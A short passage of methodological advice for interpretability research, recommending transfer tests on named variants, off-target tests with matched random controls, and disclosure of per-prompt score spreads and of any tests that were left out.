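- **Transfer to named variants.** List the variants, including those that failed, and compare each result with a circuit built for that variant.
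- **Off-target tests with controls.** Measure other tasks, make the same intervention on matched random components, and give the size of the intended effect alongside the side effects.

Researchers usually have the scores for individual prompts before they average them, so publishing the spread takes almost no extra work. Transfer and off-target tests take more work, and not every purpose requires both. Researchers who leave one out should say so, or readers may assume that the explanation would have passed it.
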